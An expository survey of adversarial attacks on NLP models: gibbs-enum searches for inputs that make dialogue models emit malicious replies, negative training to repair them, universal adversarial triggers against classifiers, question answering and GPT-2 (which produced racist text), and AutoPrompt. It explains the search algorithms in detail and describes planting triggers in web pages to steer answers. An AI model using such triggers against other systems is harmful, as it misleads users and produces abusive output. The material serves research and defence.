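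Requiring plausible wording reduced average hits modestly and minimum hits more, especially on OpenSubtitles. *Chat as Expected* (2020), a later paper on manipulating dialogue models, describes He and Glass's inputs as ungrammatical and meaningless. That description fits the inputs from the unrestricted searches better than those from the searches that used the language model, although some of the supposedly plausible Switchboard inputs repeat the same few words. *Say What I Want* (2019) instead trains a second model that, given a desired reply, writes a message that should produce it. This method needs only black-box access to the dialogue model.

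He and Glass also found that more than 70% of the malicious Ubuntu targets with a plausible minimum hit never appeared in the training data, even as part of a longer sentence. The model had learned common phrases about "killing" processes and a few joking threats, and could combine them into something that reads as a serious threat. He and Glass attribute this to training that never shows a model what not to say.

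The Ubuntu model may have been more vulnerable than the Switchboard model because its replies depend more on the user's message. Seeing the message improved predictions of the reply much more on Ubuntu than on Switchboard. An attacker gains little control by changing a message that has little effect on the reply.

### Why greedy hits were rare

A greedy hit requires every word of the target to be the model's most probable next word. These models tended to rank generic replies such as "I don't know" first. In a later experiment with similar models, a single reply made up 37.4% of all greedy outputs on the Switchboard test data. A malicious sentence can be fairly probable and still never be the greedy output. The OpenSubtitles models did produce some malicious sentences with greedy decoding, probably because their training data contained many such sentences.

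The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) says the method "hardly succeeds" on handwritten malicious replies. This fairly describes the greedy results but leaves out the sampling results.

The zeros for Ubuntu and Switchboard also don't prove that no trigger input exists. Even with attention, the search missed 17.2% of the normal Ubuntu replies, all of which had a working input. To get a definite answer, He and Glass built a toy model small enough to test completely. It read up to six characters and predicted the spelling of the next word. They ran it on all $33^6$ possible inputs, about 1.3 billion, and none produced any of 500 malicious character strings. A failed search can't explain this result, but the toy model had learned to output only single words, so the result is weak evidence about models that write whole replies.

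### Training the model not to say it

In a follow-up paper, *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) used gibbs-enum to repair the models. For each malicious target, they searched for a trigger input. If the input produced a hit, they adjusted the weights to make the target less probable after that input, and repeated the adjustment until the hit disappeared. With each adjustment, they also did some ordinary training on a real conversation to preserve the model's ability to converse. They went through the list of targets 20 times, searching for new trigger inputs each time.

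Here the model learns only that a particular reply is wrong, whereas in adversarial training with HotFlip, the model learns the correct label for an altered text.

He and Glass trained on 500 malicious sentences and tested on another 500 that were similar but not identical. They then repeated the training with 2,000 machine-written paraphrases added to the list. The table gives hit rates for unrestricted inputs, using minimum hits for Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles and average hits for Switchboard:

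| Data | Training sentences, before and after | New sentences, before and after | New sentences, after adding paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 16.4% → 0% | 12.6% → 2% | 0% |
| Switchboard | 27.8% → 3.8% | 27.6% → 13.4% | 2.6% |
| OpenSubtitles | 40.7% → 5.8% | 36.6% → 12.2% | 6% |

The drop on new sentences shows that the models learned more than a fixed list of banned replies, and the paraphrases helped a lot. Normal conversation got only slightly worse. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns real text a lower probability, rose by less than 5% in the versions with paraphrases. More than 90% of the models' ten most probable replies to ordinary messages stayed the same.

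He and Glass tested the repaired models with the same kind of search they had used in training, and with 5 sweeps and 5 starting messages, down from 50 and 10 in 2018. The low hit rates are therefore weak evidence that the models would resist a stronger or different search.

At first, the training also made common words such as "you" and "are" less probable even in normal sentences, because they appeared in so many of the insults. He and Glass reduced this problem by exempting six common words and the end-of-sentence marker from the penalty. Almost every word in the malicious sentences still became less probable, though ideally only the offensive ones would have. They left open whether the method could truly teach a model "manners".

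## Universal adversarial triggers: one string for every input

HotFlip needs a new search for every news story, and gibbs-enum needs one for every target sentence. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for one short string that causes a chosen behaviour whatever text it is attached to. They called this a universal adversarial trigger, and found triggers for text classifiers, models that answer questions about a paragraph, and GPT-2.

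Researchers already knew that one fixed pattern of pixel changes could fool an image classifier on most pictures. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes two other attempts from 2019 to do the same for text. Behjati and colleagues also searched for words to add to any sentence. Gao and Oates found a small vector that misleads a classifier when added to the embedding of every token, which an attacker couldn't do just by typing text.

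### The objective

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label positive film reviews as negative. Write $t$ for a review, $t_{adv}$ for the trigger, $f$ for the classifier and $\tilde{y}$ for the label the attacker wants. The search looks for

$$\underset{t_{adv}}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t))\right]$$

The semicolon means that the trigger goes in front of the review. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over reviews drawn from $\mathcal{T}$, so the best trigger has the lowest average loss. A trigger that works perfectly on a few reviews but fails on the rest scores poorly. Wallace and colleagues searched on one set of examples and measured success on another, so their results show how well a trigger works on texts not used to find it.

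A universal trigger makes an attack much easier to carry out. Finding the trigger still requires white-box access to some model, but using it doesn't. One person can run the search and publish the string, and anyone can then paste it in front of their own text.

Wallace and colleagues were just as interested in what triggers reveal about a model. A word that changes the answer on thousands of unrelated texts has to exploit something the model does in general, whereas a character swap that fools a classifier on one news story may depend on something peculiar to that story.

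### The search

The search combines HotFlip's linear estimate with exact checks, much as gibbs-enum does:

1. Choose a length and fill the trigger with a neutral token, such as "the the the".
2. Put the trigger in front of every text in a batch. Run the model forward and backward, and average the gradient at each trigger position over the batch.
3. Use the averaged gradient to estimate the effect of every replacement in the vocabulary. Keep the best $k$ at each position as the candidate set.
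4. Go through the positions from left to right. Try the candidates at each one, run the model on the batch, and keep the strings with the lowest true loss.
5. Repeat with further batches until the trigger settles.

For a batch of $B$ texts, the estimate for replacing the token at position $i$, with embedding $e_i$, by one with embedding $e'$ is

$$(e' - e_i)^{\top} \, \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \nabla_{e_i} \mathcal{L}_b$$

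where $\mathcal{L}_b$ is the loss on text $b$. The trigger token has the same embedding in every text, so averaging the gradients first gives the same result as making a separate estimate for each text and averaging those.

Say a batch contains three reviews. One candidate word has estimated changes in loss of −2.4, +0.9 and +0.9, and another has −0.5, −0.4 and −0.6. The first word is much better for the first review, but its average is only −0.2. The second averages −0.5, so it ranks higher.

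With three positions, 20 candidates at each and a beam width of 1, a round takes 60 exact checks on the batch. Wallace and colleagues found that checking more candidates greatly improved the results. A wider beam made little difference for classifiers but helped a lot with question answering, where they used a width of 5. Most of their other searches were greedy, with a width of 1.

They also tried taking a small gradient step and rounding to the nearest real embedding, similar to Behjati and colleagues' approach. This converged more slowly than the linear estimate. Starting the search from different random strings led to different triggers with similar losses, which suggests that a model has many effective triggers.

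### Film reviews

The first target was a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Wallace and colleagues excluded a list of sentiment words from the search, because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would arguably make it more positive.

A three-word trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. On positive reviews, a single word reduced it to 46% and ten words reduced it to 13%. For a second classifier, which builds its word representations from characters, the search produced a four-character nonsense word that lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

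The trigger for positive reviews is three unrelated words that look out of place in any review. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that these words appear 14 times on average in the training data, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews, so a simple frequency check would catch them.

Song and colleagues therefore searched for triggers that read more like English. They took a network that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase, and used the classifier's gradient to adjust the numbers rather than the words. Keeping the numbers close to their starting values kept the phrases fairly fluent. An eight-word trigger found this way lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89% to 27%. The original method was more effective, lowering accuracy to 15.5% with a trigger of the same length, but people judged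 23% of its attack texts to be natural, compared with 44% for the new method and 83% for real text.

### One word that turns entailment into contradiction

The most striking results came from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. If the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, then the hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" follows from it, and the correct label is entailment. The label is contradiction for a hypothesis that must be false and neutral for one that might be true.

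Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the hypothesis. They found each word by averaging the gradients of two models, ESIM and DA, and kept a third, DA-ELMo, out of the search to test whether the words transferred to it. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the five best words for each label.

| True label | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
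| Entailment | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Neutral | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Contradiction | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

Accuracy on entailment examples fell almost to zero, even for the model not used in the search. Adding "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis raised the share of entailment examples that DA labelled as contradictions from 1.96% to 99.43%.

Some of these answers may not be wrong, because "nobody" is a negation, and putting it in front of a true statement may make the statement false. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, found this problem when they applied the same search to a fact-checking model, which decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Eight of the 18 best triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "nowhere". On supported claims, triggers meant to make the model answer "refutes" cut its F1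 score, a measure of accuracy, from .938 to .060. Atanasova and colleagues then added a second goal to the search, keeping the altered claim close in meaning to the original. Only one of the 18 best triggers was then a negation, and the score fell only to .702. Much of the original drop probably came from claims whose meaning had changed.

The same doubt applies to the 99.43% figure, but that doubt can't explain all of the inference results. The word "championship" doesn't negate anything, yet it made DA label 98.4% of entailment examples as neutral.

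### Habits learned from the dataset

The explanation lies largely in how the examples were written. Wallace and colleagues used SNLI, a dataset in which crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) had shown that the workers took shortcuts. To write a contradiction, they often added a negation or said that someone was sleeping. To write an entailed sentence, they made the premise vaguer, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal". As a result, a simple classifier given only the hypothesis chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

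A model trained on these examples can do well by learning which words go with which label. For example, *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that an SNLI hypothesis containing a negation is a contradiction 58.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance.

To test whether triggers exploit these links, Wallace and colleagues ranked every word by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

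$$\text{PMI}(word, class) = \log \frac{p(word, class)}{p(word)\, p(class)}$$

A word's PMI with a label is zero if the word is as common under that label as it is overall. If the word is twice as common among contradictions as in the whole dataset, its PMI with that label is log 2, or about 0.69. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in SNLI, and most of the other trigger words ranked near the top for the label they produced.

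That is only a correlation, so Wallace and colleagues also used words with a high PMI for contradiction as triggers, without any search. DA's accuracy on entailment examples fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". The result for "tv" is especially informative because the word has nothing to do with negation.

The way workers wrote the dataset may also explain why contradictions were so hard to turn into entailments. Workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model can learn to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. A fixed trigger can't exploit this, because a word that appears in one premise is missing from most of the rest. Wallace and colleagues suspected this explanation but did not test it.

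### Triggers without the data, and without the gradient

If a model has learned its dataset's patterns, an attacker might be able to find triggers without seeing the data. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) did this in two stages. The first stage started from a string of "the"s and searched for text that made the model as confident as possible in one label. For positive film reviews, this produced lists of words such as "captivating" and "artistry". The second stage used these artificial texts as the batch in an ordinary trigger search.

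The results were about as good as those with real data. On one film-review classifier, both methods cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. On SNLI, one word cut accuracy on entailment examples from 90.95% to less than 0.6%. The search worked equally well when it produced artificial hypotheses without any premises, which fits the view that the models rely heavily on the hypothesis. The film-review result needs more caution, because Singla and colleagues say they excluded sentiment words, but their trigger for positive reviews contains "useless" twice.

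In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, a small project, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) returned to film reviews. They added a part-of-speech filter and a penalty for improbable wording to the 2019 search so that triggers would look like natural phrases. The triggers reduced the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews to about 4%. However, they are mostly strong insults or strong praise. Putting an insult in front of a review changes its meaning, so the classifier's new answer is often reasonable.

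Arockiaraj and colleagues' baselines are more useful than their main result. Choosing the best of a set of random triggers cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 11.3%, while gradient-guided search cut it to 8.6%. The gap was wider for negative reviews, where random triggers brought accuracy to 20.3% and gradient-guided search to 9.3%. A randomly chosen word could also cut accuracy on SNLI entailment examples to 0.6%. Random search can find an effective trigger when a model has so many of them. These comparisons are only suggestive, since they don't show that the searches used the same amount of computation.

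They also trained a classifier on triggers found during training, and its accuracy under attack rose to 48%. The starting accuracy is 12% in the abstract but 3% in the results table. The project adds no new explanation of triggers and no result firm enough to change the 2019 findings.

### Making a model give a chosen answer

Triggers can also control which answer a model picks from a passage. In SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, models answer by selecting a span of words from the paragraph. An attacker who controls a web page could add a trigger to it so that a search engine or home assistant reads out an answer the attacker chose.

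Wallace and colleagues put the chosen answer inside the trigger and kept it fixed while the search optimised the words around it. They made one trigger for each of four question types. The chosen answers were a violent phrase for "why", a politician's name for "who", "january 2014" for "when" and "new york" for "where". An attack counted as successful only if the model selected exactly the chosen answer.

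The search used BiDAF, a fairly simple model. The table gives success rates in percent, and the last three columns show transfer to models that the search never used.

| Question | BiDAF, answer alone | BiDAF, full trigger | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| Who | 13.8 | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| When | 28.6 | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
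| Where | 16.9 | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |

Adding the answer without the surrounding words worked much less often, so the words found by the search did help. Transfer was uneven, but searching with two copies of BiDAF trained from different random starting points improved it in many cases. For "where" questions, success on the ELMo version rose from 5.9% to 30.7%, while success on BiDAF itself fell slightly.

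The abstract's figure of 72% for "why" questions comes from a different test, in which Wallace and colleagues removed words from the trigger one at a time and queried the ELMo version to see which shortened trigger worked best on it. The 72.9% success rate therefore reflects some tuning on the target model, and it is based on only 155 questions.

The words around the chosen answer also work with other answers. When Wallace and colleagues replaced only the chosen answers, success rates ranged from 40.8% to 49.2%, and the rate for "why" questions rose from 31.6% to 44.5%. The trigger seems to create a context where an answer of the right type would fit.

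In another experiment supporting this, Wallace and colleagues shortened every question to its question word, such as "who?" or "when?". BiDAF then chose the answer in the trigger every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". Evidently, the other words in the full questions had often led it to the real answer instead.

Simple word statistics explain less here than they did for SNLI. The search did find "because", which has the highest PMI of any word that comes just before the answer to a "why" question. But triggers built at random from high-PMI words did only slightly better than the answer alone, and they never worked for "why" questions. Word order also matters. Shuffling the words around the answer reduced the "why" trigger's average success rate from 31.6% to 1.7%, although the "who" trigger lost only a few points.

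### The GPT-2 trigger

Earlier work by He and Glass tried to make a dialogue model output particular malicious sentences. Wallace and colleagues instead looked for a trigger that would make GPT-2 produce racist text in general, whatever followed the trigger. They chose this looser goal because a good language model adapts its continuation to what the user has written, so expecting the same sentence every time is unrealistic.

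They write the loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{Y},\, t \sim \mathcal{T}} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log\bigl(1 - p(y_i \mid t_{adv}, t, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is a set of racist statements, $y_i$ is the $i$th token of a statement and $t$ is the user's text. The loss falls as the tokens of the statements become more probable, as it does with the usual negative logarithm, but the emphasis differs. For a token with a probability of 0.01, a small increase lowers the usual loss about 100 times as fast as this one. For a token with a probability of 0.9, this loss falls nine times as fast. As written, it gives more weight to tokens that are already likely.

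Wallace and colleagues first used racist tweets as the targets and other tweets as the user's text. They then found that thirty handwritten statements, averaging roughly ten words each, worked about as well, even when the search included no user text. The smaller set was enough because the statements only had to steer the model towards a kind of content.

The search ran on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It started from six copies of the token "a" and checked 100 candidates at each position. GPT-2's tokens can be pieces of words, so a replacement can change how the trigger splits into tokens. After each replacement, the search turned the trigger back into text and split it again. It produced a nonsensical six-token string ending in a word for a racial group.

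Wallace and colleagues generated 100 continuations of the trigger and labelled them by hand, judging 63% to be explicitly racist and only 2% to be neither racial nor offensive. The four labels were meant to be exclusive, but the published percentages add up to 110, so at least one percentage must be wrong. The trigger's final word doesn't explain the result on its own, because only 2 of 100 continuations were explicitly racist when that word was the whole prompt.

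The same trigger worked on the 345-million-parameter version, where 58% of the continuations were explicitly racist and the text was more fluent. This is good evidence that the trigger transfers between two sizes of one model, although they share a tokenizer and training data. The percentages are for prompts containing only the trigger. For prompts that also contained a user's words, Wallace and colleagues give examples rather than a success rate, so the claim of universality has weaker support for the GPT-2 trigger than for the classifier triggers.

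### Attempts to explain the GPT-2 trigger

Patterns in the dataset explain the SNLI triggers well, but they don't explain why a nonsensical string leads GPT-2 to produce racist text. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) began by breaking the 2019 trigger into parts. They used Meta's language model OPT-350M, which also produced racist text when given the trigger.

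Deleting tokens from the left of the trigger made racist continuations less frequent. The trigger's four space-separated words can be arranged in 24 ways, but only 6 of these produced coherent racist text. In five of the six, the word for a racial group came last. Replacing that word with the names of other ethnic, religious or national groups still gave offensive results, while only 5 of 100 random English words did. The last word therefore supplies a subject, and the nonsense before it seems to affect what the model writes about it.

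Subhash and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation, in which the search finds a string whose representation lies in the same region as those of the target statements, so the model continues it as it would a meaningful racist sentence.

To test this, they compared variants of the trigger with several groups of sentences: the target statements, other racist text, positive sentences about various groups of people, and sentences on unrelated topics such as climate change. For each sentence, they averaged the vectors from GPT-2's final layer, which have 768 numbers per token. They then shortened the averaged vectors with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring vectors close together. The trigger was closer to the target statements and the other racist text than to the rest. This pattern held for a range of settings and for compressed vectors of up to 250 numbers.

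They repeated the test with triggers for two other topics, opposition to vaccines and the claim that the Earth is flat. These triggers were also close to their target texts, but they were close to sentences arguing the opposite too. Their continuations sometimes supported vaccination or rejected the flat Earth. A trigger's position may therefore capture the topic better than the opinion.

This evidence is preliminary. The study covers three triggers, and Subhash and colleagues warn that compressing the vectors may give an incomplete picture. A more basic problem is that the similarity could be a result of the trigger's effect rather than its cause. The model prepares its prediction of the next token in the final layer, so a string that leads to racist text might be expected to resemble racist text there. ChatGPT also wrote the comparison sentences on other subjects, so differences in style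 may account for part of the distance. A stronger test would move the representation of a harmless prompt into the same region and see whether the output changed.

*FlipJev* (2026) studies universal suffixes, found without gradients, on Jev, a model that makes decisions about documents. If the suffixes worked because Jev followed them as commands, an instruction marking the boundary of the document should have weakened them. But the suffixes changed the answer on 155 of 264 documents with that instruction, compared with 122 without it. This favours the explanation that particular words push the answer one way whatever they ask for, much as "nobody" does in SNLI.

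## AutoPrompt: the same search used to find useful prompts

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) adapted the search used to find universal triggers, which lower a model's accuracy, to find prompts that raise it. It searches for a short string that, added to every input, makes a language model do a task well without any change to its weights.

AutoPrompt was meant to show what a model has already learned. Developers usually adapt a pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples. If the fine-tuned model then recognises positive film reviews, it is hard to tell whether it learned about sentiment from its original training or from the labelled reviews. Another approach keeps the model fixed and trains a small "probing classifier" on its internal vectors, but the classifier itself might learn the task. A prompt adds only text, but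 writing a good one by hand takes guesswork, and a poor one can make a capable model look incapable.

### Turning a task into a blank

AutoPrompt works with masked language models, which learn to fill in a hidden token from the words on both sides of it. Shin and colleagues used the 110-million-parameter version of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with 355 million parameters.

A template sets the order of the parts of a prompt. For film reviews, the review comes first, then the trigger tokens, which are the same for every review, and then a blank. The best trigger for RoBERTa turned the review "a real joy." into "a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ____."

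The model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. To turn these into a label, AutoPrompt gives each label $y$ a set of label tokens $\mathcal{V}_y$ and adds up their probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{V}_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x_{\text{prompt}})$$

Suppose the positive set contains "marvelous" and "philanthrop", with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, and the negative set contains "worse" and "incompetence", with probabilities of 0.005 and 0.002. The positive set totals 0.04 and the negative set 0.007, so the answer is "positive".

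### The search

1. Put the model's marker for a hidden token at every trigger position.
2. Take a batch of labelled examples. Run the model forward and backward to get the gradient of the correct label's log-probability with respect to the embedding at one trigger position.
3. Score every token in the vocabulary by the dot product of its embedding with that gradient, and keep the best $k$ as the candidate set.
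4. Try each candidate in the prompt, run the model on a second batch, and keep the candidate that gives the correct labels the highest probability.
5. Measure the new prompt on development data, a set of examples kept out of both batches. Repeat from step 2, and at the end return the prompt that did best on the development data at any point.

In symbols, step 3 is

$$\mathcal{V}_{\text{cand}} = \underset{w \in \mathcal{V}}{\text{top-}k}\left[ w_{\text{in}}^{\top} \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) \right]$$

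where $w_{\text{in}}$ is the embedding of token $w$. As in gibbs-enum, this is HotFlip's linear estimate without the term for the current token. The best tokens have the highest scores because the search is raising a log-probability rather than lowering a loss. In the experiments on film reviews, $k$ was 10 or 100.

The second batch makes the exact check stricter. A token that scores well on the first batch only because of some peculiarity of those examples, such as several reviews of the same film, is less likely to score well on a new batch. The development data provides another check, since a later prompt can be worse than an earlier one.

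### Choosing the label tokens

When the task is to name a person's birthplace, the right answer is itself a token. Labels such as "positive" or "entailment" have no obvious matching token, so AutoPrompt chooses tokens for them automatically.

It first trains a simple classifier to predict the label from $h$, the vector that the model computes at the blank:

$$p(y \mid h) \propto \exp(h \cdot \mathbf{y} + \beta_y)$$

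AutoPrompt learns the vector $\mathbf{y}$ and the number $\beta_y$ separately for each label. The language model also uses a dot product with $h$ to score how well each word fits the blank, but with the word's output embedding in place of $\mathbf{y}$. AutoPrompt therefore feeds each word's output embedding to the classifier as if it were $h$, and picks the words with the highest probability for each label. The model tends to give these words higher scores in contexts where the label is correct.

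Some of the chosen tokens make sense, such as "marvelous" for positive reviews, but BERT's positive tokens included "partnership". In natural language inference, the tokens for contradiction included "nobody", the word that had turned entailments into contradictions in the trigger experiments, while those for entailment and neutral were mostly word fragments. The prompts were also most precise on contradictions. RoBERTa was right 84.9% of the time when it answered "contradiction", compared with 65.1% for "entailment" and 57.3% for "neutral".

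Using three label tokens instead of one raised accuracy on film reviews by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, while the length of the trigger made little difference. The finished prompt contains no trained parameters, but AutoPrompt uses labelled data to choose both the trigger and the words that count as answers.

### Results on sentiment and inference

The first test used SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. For comparison, Shin and colleagues wrote a prompt by hand before running the search, which added "this movie was ____" to each sentence, with "fantastic" and "terrible" as the label tokens. The table shows percent accuracy on the test set.

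| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 63.2 | 85.2 |
| AutoPrompt | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Probing classifier | 83.4 | 88.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 93.5 | 96.7 |

RoBERTa's 91.4% is impressive for a model that nobody had trained to label reviews. The gap between the handwritten and automatic prompts is harder to interpret, because the handwritten one was a single attempt with one word per label, while the automatic one came from two days of searching on eight graphics cards.

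On natural language inference, the results depended on the mix of labels. Shin and colleagues used SICK-E, which has about 10,000 sentence pairs, 56.7% of them neutral. On the full set, RoBERTa reached 65.0% with AutoPrompt and 72.6% with a probing classifier. On a version with equal numbers of all three labels, it reached 69.3% with AutoPrompt and 49.4% with the classifier. With only entailments and contradictions, BERT reached 85.7% with AutoPrompt and 95.6% with fine-tuning. Shin and colleagues call these two results comparable, but the prompted model made more than three times as many errors.

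The paper also compares AutoPrompt with fine-tuning on 10, 100 and 1,000 training examples. A bug affected these results in the EMNLP conference version and was later corrected. In the corrected figure, fine-tuning does better on film reviews. On inference, AutoPrompt does about as well as fine-tuned BERT and clearly better than fine-tuned RoBERTa, which sometimes failed to learn the task. The introduction still states that AutoPrompt beats fine-tuning when data is scarce, which is a broader claim than the corrected results support.

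### Results on facts

LAMA, a 2019 benchmark, tests whether a model can complete statements of fact. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. AutoPrompt searched for one trigger for each of 41 relations, using up to 1,000 training facts per relation that weren't in the test set. Shin and colleagues kept proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the training data out of the triggers, so that the search couldn't put common answers in the prompt.

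The table shows the percentage of BERT's first choices that were correct. LPAQA is an earlier method that collects candidate prompts by searching Wikipedia and paraphrasing, then picks the best one. The test facts in the last column come from the same collection as AutoPrompt's training facts.

| Prompt | LAMA test set | Same source as training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 26.4 |
| LPAQA | 34.1 | 31.2 |
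| AutoPrompt, 5 tokens | 42.9 | 45.4 |
| AutoPrompt, 7 tokens | 43.3 | 45.6 |

Results for individual relations often differ greatly from the averages. For a musician's genre, the handwritten prompt "plays ____ music" was right 0.75% of the time and AutoPrompt's prompt 55.42%. For "is the capital of", the handwritten prompt was right 73.93% of the time and AutoPrompt's 40.17%. The search helps most when the relation is hard to put into a short phrase, and it can miss a good phrase that a person would think of immediately.

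In another test, the input also included a sentence that stated the fact, so the model could take the answer from the text instead of relying on its training. With AutoPrompt, BERT gave the right answer 90.73% of the time, compared with 57.95% for a model trained specifically to extract relations from text.

BERT may have already learned many of these facts. To check, Shin and colleagues replaced each answer in the text with a random one, for example changing an actor's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, and ran the search again on the falsified sentences. The specialised model scored about the same as before, 58.81%, but BERT fell to 56.43%, so much of its earlier success had evidently come from memorised facts. On the falsified text, BERT still did far better with AutoPrompt's prompts than with handwritten ones, which reached 28.02%.

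### What a successful prompt proves

"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?", which introduced LAMA, describes LAMA scores as a lower bound on the factual knowledge a model contains. If BERT completes "Dante was born in ____" with "Florence", the information must have come from BERT, because the prompt doesn't contain it. If BERT fails, a different wording might have worked. Shin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own prompts. Their prompts did little better than chance on two other datasets, but they say this doesn't show that BERT lacks the ability to do those tasks. They conclude from their higher LAMA scores that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested.

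That conclusion depends on the search learning nothing about the answers. But Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that the training facts contain plenty of clues, even though they don't overlap with the test facts. Always giving the most common training answer for each relation gets 17.3% of LAMA right. A simple word-counting classifier, trained on the same facts with no language model, gets 24.6%. It can learn that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

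To see whether prompts can exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues searched for prompts on versions of BERT with randomised parameters. When they randomised only the embeddings, AutoPrompt still found prompts that produced some correct answers. When they randomised the whole network, AutoPrompt scored 0%, but their own method, OptiPrompt, still produced correct answers. A fully randomised network contains no stored facts, so a correct answer to an optimised prompt can't by itself prove that a model has stored the fact.

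AutoPrompt also learned common answers when it searched on the real BERT. For six relations, its prompt made BERT give the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. Asked what position a person held, BERT answered "bishop" for everyone in the test. The ban on proper nouns and known answers didn't prevent this, because a prompt can favour an answer without containing it. For the relation "continent", the correct answer is Antarctica in about 72% of cases, and AutoPrompt's accuracy was 70.36%, compared with 25.44% for the handwritten prompt. With AutoPrompt's prompt, BERT placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

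Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact counted as easy if the word-counting classifier or a randomised BERT, trained on the same facts, could predict it, and as hard otherwise.

| Prompt | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

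On hard facts, AutoPrompt's advantage over handwritten prompts shrinks to 2.4 points. By a rough calculation, more than four fifths of its overall gain comes from facts a model could have guessed from the training data. The split between easy and hard facts can't show whether BERT knew or guessed a particular fact, since BERT may also know some of the easy ones, and some of the hard ones may be guessable in ways the three models missed.

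*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) went further and argued that better prompts are just better matched to the dataset. The paper introduced WIKI-UNI, a set of facts with the same 41 relations as LAMA, in which every answer to a relation is equally common. With handwritten prompts, BERT's score fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI, while its answers hardly changed. BERT's five most frequent answers for each relation made up 52% of its predictions on WIKI-UNI, although the five most common correct answers covered less than 8% of the facts.

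Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, giving BERT prompts such as "____ was born in ____". In more than half of the relations, the answer probabilities correlated strongly with BERT's predictions for real subjects. The researchers then used the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far these subject-free probabilities were from the actual distribution of answers in LAMA. Handwritten prompts had an average divergence of 12.27 and a score of 30.36%, LPAQA's had 10.40 and 39.49%, and AutoPrompt's had 10.27 and 40.36%.

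Three averages are weak evidence for a general law, but one example is hard to explain any other way. When the task was to find where people worked, the prompt "used to work in" was right 11.01% of the time, while "was born in", which describes a different relation, was right 40.25% of the time.

Still, always giving the most common answer on WIKI-UNI would score only 1.68%, about a tenth of BERT's score, so BERT wasn't only guessing. Some of the difference may come from clues in names, but some is probably knowledge. BERT's score may also be lower than on LAMA partly because it would have seen WIKI-UNI's answers less often in training.

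Shin and colleagues had already acknowledged part of the problem. They noted that their prompts often just made the most common label more likely, and they suggested using more balanced training data. A follow-up by Cao, Lin and colleagues, *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (2022), identified three sources of bias in prompt-based tests and proposed a statistical correction for them.

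*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested each fact with many different prompts and found that models hold more facts than the best single template reveals. This supports the lower-bound argument's claim that a model may hold a fact even when a prompt fails to retrieve it. An optimised prompt's score can therefore be too high, because some correct answers are guesses, or too low, because one wording doesn't retrieve every fact the model holds.

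*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as encoded if at least one context gets the model to reproduce it, and as known only if the model can recall it however the question is worded. A prompt found by search could at best show that a fact is encoded, and only after researchers rule out the guesses that Zhong and colleagues describe.

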